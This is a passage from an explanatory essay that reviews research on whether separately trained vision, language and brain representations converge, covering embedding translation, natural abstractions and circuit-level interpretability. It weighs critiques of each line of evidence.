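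Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it scored when compared with vision models. Better vision models also scored higher when compared with language models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a set of 19 tasks had geometries more similar to one another. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, which means that they shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours. This is far below the maximum of 1 but 16 times the chance level, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. The researchers leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

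They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, large networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't. Under certain conditions, the best solution makes the similarity of two items a and b equal, up to a constant, to

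log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8 ≈ 2.1. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures would occur together exactly as often as the sentences, so both networks would learn the same similarities. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) claims a theorem of this kind, in which separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation.

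Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect two models' representations to match only as far as the models' data contain the same information.

### Agreement on categories but not on details

The neighbour score depends heavily on how many items are searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection does not by itself eliminate agreement.

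In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any vehicle, because nothing is closer. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable matches, but they differ. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. But 1% is about ten items in a collection of 1,024 and 150,000 in a collection of 15 million, so the original score measured agreement about broad categories.

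They found the same contrast with representational similarity analysis on ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind were similar along the remaining directions too, so those directions were not just noise. More detailed captions improved the agreement, but only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

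*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise simply because models get bigger. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. With a limited number of items, it gives a positive score even to unrelated models, and this false similarity grows with the number of units per layer. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

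Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture. They repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data many times, including the search for the best layers, and find the level τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. If the raw score is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, for example, the corrected score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

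After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly place the same items near each other, but that the evidence for convergence of the whole geometry largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, though, so some of that evidence remains.

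The two critiques seem to contradict each other mainly because they mean different things by "local". Gröger and colleagues find agreement about neighbours, while Koepke and colleagues find it only in the broad outline. But Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, which Koepke and colleagues would count as a coarse comparison. Together, the results suggest that vision and language models both place a cat closer to a dog than to a bus, but probably differ in which of a thousand other cats they place closest to it.

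### Whether newer models still converge

If the hypothesis is right, language models should keep becoming more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the earlier trend when ability is measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the Wikipedia captions are partly to blame, because many are short and describe little of the picture. They compared 21 language models with a vision model, using different sets of captions. The correlation between a language model's result on a general knowledge test and its neighbour score was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still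 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone can't explain the difference. Skill at mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with the neighbour score, perhaps because pictures offer little help with arithmetic.

This is a good answer to the claim that the trend has stopped, but not to the objection about detail, because Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours. In their results, a vision model and a language model can score above 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The vision-language score is higher than the score between CLIP's picture and text networks, even though CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so a high neighbour score is evidently not the same thing as skill at finding the right caption.

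On the Wikipedia items, the agreement appeared mainly in the later layers, though it was never strongest in the last one. About 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of it, while the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. The shared geometry as a whole therefore has a rough location in the network, which is a weak form of the second level, "same region or depth", but this doesn't give any single concept a place.

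### Translating between text models

A neighbour score compares two models without translating one model's representations into the other's. Translation is a harder test, especially without any examples of which representations correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines and similar systems use to represent a passage's meaning. They conjecture that models trained on the same kind of data for the same purpose share a structure that makes this translation possible.

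Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator on a million passages from each model, with no passage in both sets. Three main requirements guide the training:

- a second network, which tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail
- an embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started
- passages that were close together should stay close together

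For the test, the researchers translated a passage's embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings in the other model belonged to the same passage. The table shows how often it did for four pairs of models. The familiar text came from the same source as the training data, a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

| From and to | Familiar text, no translation | Familiar text, translated | Medical records, translated |
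|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last pair needed no translation. GTE, Stella and E5 are all based on BERT, an older language model, and each can find almost every passage in the others' embeddings directly. They have probably kept much of a common coordinate system, like the fine-tuned copies in an earlier section, so these pairs are weak evidence of convergence. The other pairs are much better evidence, because their embeddings don't match at all until the translator rotates or reshapes them.

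The failures on medical records fit the finding that agreement is coarse. When embeddings were translated from GTR to E5, their average cosine similarity to the target was nearly as high for medical records (0.82) as for familiar passages (0.83). Yet the translated embedding of a medical record led to the right record only 1% of the time. Medical records presumably resemble one another more than general passages do, so an error that is harmless among varied texts can lead to the wrong record. The translator had also never trained on medical records.

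Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, reports a simpler and more reliable method. It matches clusters of passages by the distances between them and then fits a rotation, much as Marcos-Manchón and colleagues later did with brain activity. It needs about 60,000 passages instead of two million. Because the final map is linear, the two models have a matching subspace on the scale, as well as a similar geometry. Such translation poses a practical risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into a known model's space and work out what the documents are about.

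Matching pictures with words in this way is harder. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues classified pictures into ten categories without any paired examples. Their method was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from small, restricted collections and don't extend to realistic data.

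### Directions that work in another model

These comparisons all measure what researchers can read from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. Murphy and Brostow (2026) come closer to testing what models use in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how these directions are arranged across 23 language models from five families.

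In late layers, the arrangements in models from different families had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. They used a version of CKA that corrects for the false similarity between unrelated models. Much of the agreement was already in the fixed vectors that a model uses to choose its output words, which had a similarity of 0.64 on their own.

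They next used some of the words to fit a rotation between two models, then used that rotation to transfer the directions of other words. The transferred directions pushed the second model towards the same words 92% as well as directions transferred with the best unrestricted linear map. They also took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model that had only read text, rotated it, and added it to the picture part of a model that accepts images. The image model then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog.

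That model had learned from pictures and text together, so the researchers repeated the test with image classifiers that had not been trained on text. A rotated word direction raised the score of the matching category above almost all others. However, people had labelled the training pictures with category names, such as dog breeds. Training on these labels may have helped to arrange the classifiers' directions as language does.

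The experiment shows that similar geometry can help control another model, but finding the rotation requires words whose directions are known in both models.

### A simpler cause than a shared reality

Two models may have similar geometry because they learned from similar data. Text and image collections from the internet overlap heavily in what they describe, and Koepke and colleagues would expect this overlap to make models agree about broad categories. People rarely photograph or write about a random sample of the world. For example, they photograph dogs, call them dogs, and mention them alongside cats.

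Ramidi and Scharp accept that different models share a geometry but reject the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. All the available data come from people, who have similar bodies and brains and live on the same planet, so a structure common to all the data could be specific to human life. Huh and colleagues themselves mention a related bias in how researchers build models. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and they tend to choose similar designs.

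These explanations are compatible, because human data are also data about the world, but they predict different results. If overlap in the data is the main cause, two models should agree less when researchers remove shared subjects from one of the training sets. If the structure of the world is the main cause, models trained on separate collections should still agree, as long as each collection is rich enough. Comparing the models that researchers usually study can't settle this, because their huge training sets are hard to separate. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the next section discusses, makes a similar claim about the world.

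### What predicting a brain region shows

Huh and colleagues also cite similarities between networks and brains as evidence of convergence. Most of this evidence comes from studies that use the story study's method but replace the word vectors with a language model's activations. The model's middle layers usually predict brain activity best.

A successful prediction shows that researchers can recover information related to the voxel's response from the model. The prediction would be the same for any order of the model's units, so it doesn't show that the model and the brain hold that information in matching positions.

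It also does not show that the two geometries match. A model that distinguishes a thousand subjects could perfectly predict a region that responds equally to all faces and to nothing else, but nobody could recover the thousand subjects from that region's responses. A regression on thousands of units can also score highly for reasons that have little to do with how brain-like the model is, as Gröger and colleagues note in passing.

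In 2024, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues selected sentences and pictures that several models represent similarly, and others that the models represent differently. The models predicted brain responses better for the items they represented similarly. If each model resembled the brain because of features specific to that model, they should have predicted responses to both sets about equally well. The difference suggests that the features the models have in common are also the ones they share with the brain.

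The result is stronger evidence than a single good prediction, because the researchers chose the items in advance to produce a difference. But the two sets of items may also differ in other ways. For example, an unusual sentence structure might disrupt each model differently and also make people's responses less consistent. The structure could then explain both effects without a shared representation.

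In a 2025 study described by Ramidi and Scharp, Maria Ryskina and colleagues asked whether models resemble the brain in more than how they handle language. They used brain scans of people who had been shown the same concepts as sentences, clouds of related words and pictures. The researchers found three regions that responded consistently to a concept in all three forms, then compared the geometry there with that of 15 language and vision–language models. The match was statistically significant, even in regions that respond little to language.

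That makes it unlikely that the similarity between the models and the brain reflects only features of sentences, such as grammar or length. The match may still have been weak. In another study that Ramidi and Scharp discuss, the geometry of a language model and that of people's electrical brain responses had a correlation of only about 0.086. The three regions also respond consistently to many different concepts, so they are not the location of any single concept.

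### Features from a sparse autoencoder on a map of the cortex

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to ask which parts of a model's information predict the brain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, trained them on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4 to sort the features into types, such as features for meaning or for grammar, and had two students check a sample. They then predicted the brain activity of eight people who had listened to 27 stories. The results for the best layer of GPT-2 XL were:

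| Features used | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.304 |
| Features for meaning | 0.285 |
| Random features with the same total variation | 0.213 |
| The same number of random features | 0.198 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that the features for meaning recover 94% of the full correlation. Random features recover 65–70%, so the features for meaning do better in these data, but by much less than it seems from the 94% alone. Thousands of features of almost any kind can evidently recover much of the correlation.

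The researchers also divided the features for meaning into five groups, such as emotion, social life and space, and tested how well each group predicted each of five regions of the cortex. Based on three earlier studies, including the story atlas by Huth and colleagues, they had predicted which ten of the 25 combinations would be strongest. Seven combinations were significant after correction for multiple tests, and the whole pattern correlated with the predictions at 0.72. Features for emotion, for example, predicted the front of the temporal lobe well.

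This is a stricter test than searching for a pattern afterwards, but the paper contains inconsistencies. It reports seven significant combinations, six of them predicted, but lists eight, all of them predicted. It also reports that removing the features for meaning lowers the explained variation by 0.14, although the full model explains only 0.092, which is impossible if both figures are squared correlations. The new recordings also come from Huth's laboratory, so they are not a fully independent test of its atlas. The match between features and regions is best treated as tentative until another group repeats the analysis.

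Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed would change many individual features, but sorting thousands of them into a few groups should make the result less sensitive to those changes. Even if the match holds up, only the regions have positions, because the features are numbered arbitrarily in the dictionary.

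## Whether shared structure makes networks interpretable

If separately trained networks share features or geometry, someone who understands one of them may already know a good deal about the next. Several authors have defended parts of an argument that goes further and concludes that people can come to understand neural networks in general:

1. Systems that learn about the same world come to represent it in similar ways.
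2. The concepts they arrive at are mostly ones that people also have.
3. Researchers can find these concepts inside a network and name them.
4. What researchers learn about one network therefore carries over to others, and people can understand networks in general.

### Where the argument comes from

The universality hypothesis from the first section is the claim that networks converge. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that different image networks form similar features and similar circuits, which are groups of features and weights that compute something together. For example, four networks of different designs all had units that detect curves. The researchers called their evidence anecdotal and left open whether such simple features are typical or exceptional. The later counts of matching units suggest that most single units have no close counterpart in other networks.

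Olah and colleagues also asked what would follow if the hypothesis were false. They compared this to a world where every animal species had an unrelated anatomy. Biologists there would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Convergence therefore affects how widely a finding applies, but a network unlike any other could still be understandable.

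The claim that networks learn human concepts comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
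- Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems find and use roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of jiggling atoms, but its effect on the rest of a gearbox depends on little more than its angle of rotation. Measuring almost any part of the gear also gives its rotation speed. If a patch 2 cm from the axle moves at 10 cm per second and a patch 4 cm from the axle moves at 20 cm per second, both give 5 radians per second. The movement of a single atom cannot, in practice, be worked out from the rest of the gear.

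*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's work on the forum LessWrong, includes a proof of one result behind this idea, the telephone theorem. In a chain where each variable depends only on the one before it, information about the start can only stay the same or fall:

I(X₁; X₂) ≥ I(X₁; X₃) ≥ I(X₁; X₄) ≥ … ≥ 0

Here I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Since it never rises along the chain and can't go below zero, it must level off, and the information that remains must then pass from step to step almost without loss. Suppose a message consists of two yes-or-no answers, and each person in a chain repeats the first perfectly but reverses the second 10% of the time. The first answer stays intact, but after n steps the second answer's correlation with the original is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.11 after ten steps and 0.01 after twenty.

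The theorem is about what information survives in the world, so it doesn't prove that a network will learn that information in a form people recognise. A gear's speed and its temperature both survive, but so does any mixture of them, such as speed plus twice the temperature. A network could represent two such mixtures and lose no information, though neither would be a concept that an engineer uses. The review therefore treats it as a separate claim that learning systems use a limited set of distinct concepts instead of arbitrary mixtures. Without this claim, the hypothesis would predict only that the systems' subspaces match. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem when different random seeds give different axes for the same subspace.

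Wentworth proposed testing the hypothesis in simulated worlds. Researchers would calculate which information reaches distant parts of a simulation, check whether people recognise it, and see whether different learning systems acquire it. In 2021, he wrote that the tools for this did not yet exist. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers have worked on them since.

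### Radical optimism and the reward sites of the brain

*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, a 2021 LessWrong post, uses the brain to argue that people can understand powerful learning systems. Its author, interpretability researcher Quintin, asks readers to imagine receiving a collection of AI systems from an alien, some about as smart as a rat and some as smart as a person. Each is unique, has learned from different data and runs on its own hardware. Researchers have only 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per system, each much larger than the circuits they want to study.

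Quintin then asks readers to guess whether the researchers would find places in the hardware that correspond to reward, and whether these would be "fairly consistent across different AIs". Quintin writes that this seems very unlikely, given the slow progress in interpreting artificial networks. But in 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that electrical current in certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding and influenced the rat's behaviour. Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963, and Quintin adds that the method has worked in every vertebrate tested so far.

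Brains did not evolve to be easy to interpret. Quintin infers from this that there must be powerful designs that people can interpret, and that engineers who aim for them should do better than evolution did. This conclusion is about systems people could build and doesn't depend on brains and networks sharing concepts. The post describes the brain's regional specialization as only "somewhat consistent(ish)", but suggests that knowing roughly what a region does may help researchers work out what its cells do.

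The post also suggests that current networks might be harder to interpret than brains, partly because of dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step. If the share is 10% and a single unit represents trees, the network loses the concept 10% of the time. With three such units, it loses the concept only when all three are off, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread each concept over several units. Quintin accepts that neuroscience results are probably less impressive than they seem, because of selective publication and overselling.

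The reward sites are good evidence that crude tools can find and influence an important function in a complicated brain, but poor evidence that learning systems converge. Vertebrates share an ancestry and their brains develop in similar ways, which can explain why the sites are in similar places. The alien systems in the thought experiment and the hidden units of two separately trained networks need not have anything like this in common.

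One reader of the post objected that a brain needs redundancy to survive blows and parasites, and that this is why a large electrode works at all. Quintin replied that the random disturbances in a network's training are far more common than blows to the head. Another reader pointed out that the reward sites match the human idea of reward only roughly, and that relying on such a rough match to judge whether a superhuman AI is safe could be disastrous. The second objection seems stronger, because finding a reward site doesn't reveal what the animal wants.

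### Shared concepts that people can't read

Even if two networks have exactly the same geometry, researchers may not know what any of it means. Comparing two identical copies of a book in an undeciphered script does not help anyone read it. Similarly, a program can translate one model's text embeddings into another's without revealing which property of a text any direction represents. To interpret a shared structure, researchers have to connect it to something they already understand.

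Language models are easier to interpret because they are trained on text that people wrote to express their own concepts. This is true whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, but there is less reason to expect familiar concepts in a network trained on other data, such as protein structures.

Some features that recur across networks have no everyday name, but that is not always a serious obstacle to interpreting them. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side of a small patch of the picture and smooth areas on the other. These "high-low frequency detectors" appeared in the same four networks as the curve detectors, and they probably help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Few people would have thought of this concept in advance, but the researchers could describe it in a sentence once they had found it.

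Harder concepts may take more than a sentence to explain. The review of Wentworth's work describes a claim that people and other general learners can in principle acquire any natural abstraction, much as someone who has never seen snow learns what it is from a few examples. The review adds that a larger system may track more detail than a human mind can handle. If so, a network could share a concept with every other large network and still be hard for people to understand.

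Two features can also seem the same because few test inputs distinguish them. Olah and colleagues give the example of one unit that detects fur and another that detects the body of a dog. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test pictures show dogs and only 10 show other furry animals. If the first unit responds to all 1,010 furry animals and the second only to the dogs, their responses correlate at over 0.99. But the first unit also responds to cats, so a researcher who labels both units "dog" will often be wrong about the first one when the pictures include many cats.

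Whole models can differ in this way too. The review of Wentworth's work cites a 2019 study by McCoy, Min and Linzen, which found that separately trained copies of BERT generalised differently to other tasks. Agreement between models on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on unfamiliar ones, and people often want to understand a network because they can't test it on every input it might receive.

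### One circle, two algorithms

We can know what a network represents without knowing how it uses that information. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2.

In one solution, called the Clock, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. For inputs a and b, the network gives each possible answer c the score

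cos(ω(a + b − c))

where ω is the angle for one step, here 30 degrees. The score is cos 360° = 1 for the answer 2, cos 330° ≈ 0.87 for 3 and cos 180° = −1 for 8, so the network chooses 2. In practice, it combines the scores from several circles with different values of ω.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second solution, which also starts with numbers on a circle. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 6, this point is in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees, and twice 210 is again 420. For 1 and 1, it is in the direction of 1, at 30 degrees, and twice 30 is 60. Both pairs add up to 2, and both halfway points are on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a point is on.

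The halfway point gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle. For 1 and 7, it is exactly at the centre, where it has no direction and says nothing about the answer. The score is therefore

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The first factor is cos 30° ≈ 0.87 for 8 and 6, but cos 90° = 0 for 1 and 7. A Pizza network needs other circles, with different values of ω, to add pairs like 1 and 7.

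The two networks both arrange the numbers in a circle but use different algorithms, so a researcher who compared only the arrangements might wrongly conclude that they work the same way. With a single circle, the Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides, which someone who had studied only the Clock would not expect. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports sharp switches between the two algorithms as researchers vary the network's width and attention strength. Many networks also run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and some use solutions without a circle.

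These differences appeared when researchers changed the network's design, so they don't show that changing the seed alone would have the same effect. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) comes closer to testing the seed alone. It extends the work on modular addition to other mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, such as the six ways of reordering three cards. Networks can solve these tasks by representing each operation as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. Most groups allow several sets of matrices. According to the review of Wentworth's work, the networks learned different sets, and learned them in different orders, even when they had the same design and were trained on the data in the same order.

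In modular addition, the choice of circle plays the same role. With 113 numbers, there are (113 − 1)/2 = 56 possible circles, and a network needs only a few. A researcher who knew the general method would know to look for circles in a new network, but not which ones it uses. Searching through 56 circles is still much easier than starting with no idea of the method.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions all implement one abstract algorithm. The Clock and the Pizza could both implement it and still differ, like the decimal and binary cash registers in the first section. A more abstract description fits more networks but predicts less about each one. To predict which pairs of numbers a particular circle will fail on, a researcher has to know which version the network uses.

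### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Researchers may also find several incompatible explanations of a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR (yes if exactly one of two inputs is on). The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and testing whether it still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

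They then tried to assign a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each unit in these circuits. An average of 535.8 different assignments fitted each circuit, making about 45,500 explanations in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, by choosing an algorithm first and then looking for its steps in the network. They tried two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

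To test a possible location for a step, the researchers replaced the activations there with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to parts of the network.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

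These counts are higher than the number of truly different explanations, because a working circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as another circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler circuits did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. They found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, though the decline stopped being significant after four functions. Large language models do many things at once, so they might have fewer explanations for their size than these tiny networks, but nobody can check every circuit in such a model to find out.

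Networks are also harder to compare if one network contains thousands of working circuits. Researchers may find the same circuit in two networks because they searched both in the same way, or find different circuits in two networks that work identically. A fair comparison would start by repeating the search within one network to see how much the results vary, as with sparse autoencoders.

### Finding a concept again

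A network can be understandable without a concept having a fixed place in it, as long as researchers can easily find the concept again. Neuroscientists do this for the face area in each new participant, using a test called a functional localiser. They mainly carry over the test from one brain to the next, along with a rough idea of where to look.

Localisers can work in networks too, but those for mathematics and social reasoning were much less reliable than the one for language. Researchers therefore have to check in each new model that the units they find affect its behaviour. A localiser also requires two sets of inputs that differ in a known way, so it can only find concepts that researchers already have in mind.

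When a feature recurs, that is evidence that it isn't an accident of one training run. Suppose a real feature reappears in a new run 80% of the time, and an accidental one 5% of the time. Each reappearance then multiplies the odds that the feature is real by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and three reappearances multiply them by 4,096 if the runs are independent. But if the runs all use the same photographs and search method, a flaw in either could produce the same false finding every time. A feature that doesn't recur can still be real, because a network may have learned something that other networks didn't.

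Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues note that one could judge explanations by whether they help people predict and control a network. They mention a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which would make the resulting explanation misleading. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that their explanations still let them predict and manipulate the model. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but give the same predictions.

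The comparison with physics works only if the competing explanations agree wherever people will rely on them. The two formulations of mechanics always agree, but two explanations of a network may agree on every tested input and differ on others. Being able to control a model's answer is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since the editing experiments showed that researchers can change an answer by editing places that don't seem to hold the relevant information. A successful edit may be enough for someone who only wants to correct a model's answer about the Space Needle, but judging whether a model will behave safely in a new situation requires an explanation that has made correct predictions in situations unlike those used to develop it.

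### What brains add to the argument

Neuroscience shows that researchers can learn a lot about a system without a complete map of it. They used scans and electrical stimulation to find out what the face area contributes, although its position varies from person to person. Researchers can study artificial networks the same way, by locating a function in each network and then interfering with it.

Animals also provide some evidence of convergence. In a summary quoted in the review of Wentworth's work, Jan Kirchner reports that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have cells that respond to lines of a particular orientation. But these cells form pinwheels in only some species, so very different brains can have similar responses without a similar layout. An edge detector is a simple feature, though, so this doesn't show that the same animals would share more abstract concepts.

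The regular layout of human brains is no reason to expect artificial networks to be understandable. That layout depends at least partly on anatomy that standard networks don't have, and knowing it has not been enough to explain how the brain works. For example, neuroscientists can locate the face area but still disagree about what it does.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says interpretability aims for the equivalent of a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal how an AI model works. Researchers can already record the activation of every unit in a network, while no brain scan can record every neuron. It is harder to work out what those activations represent and how the network uses them, and a more precise scan would not solve that problem.
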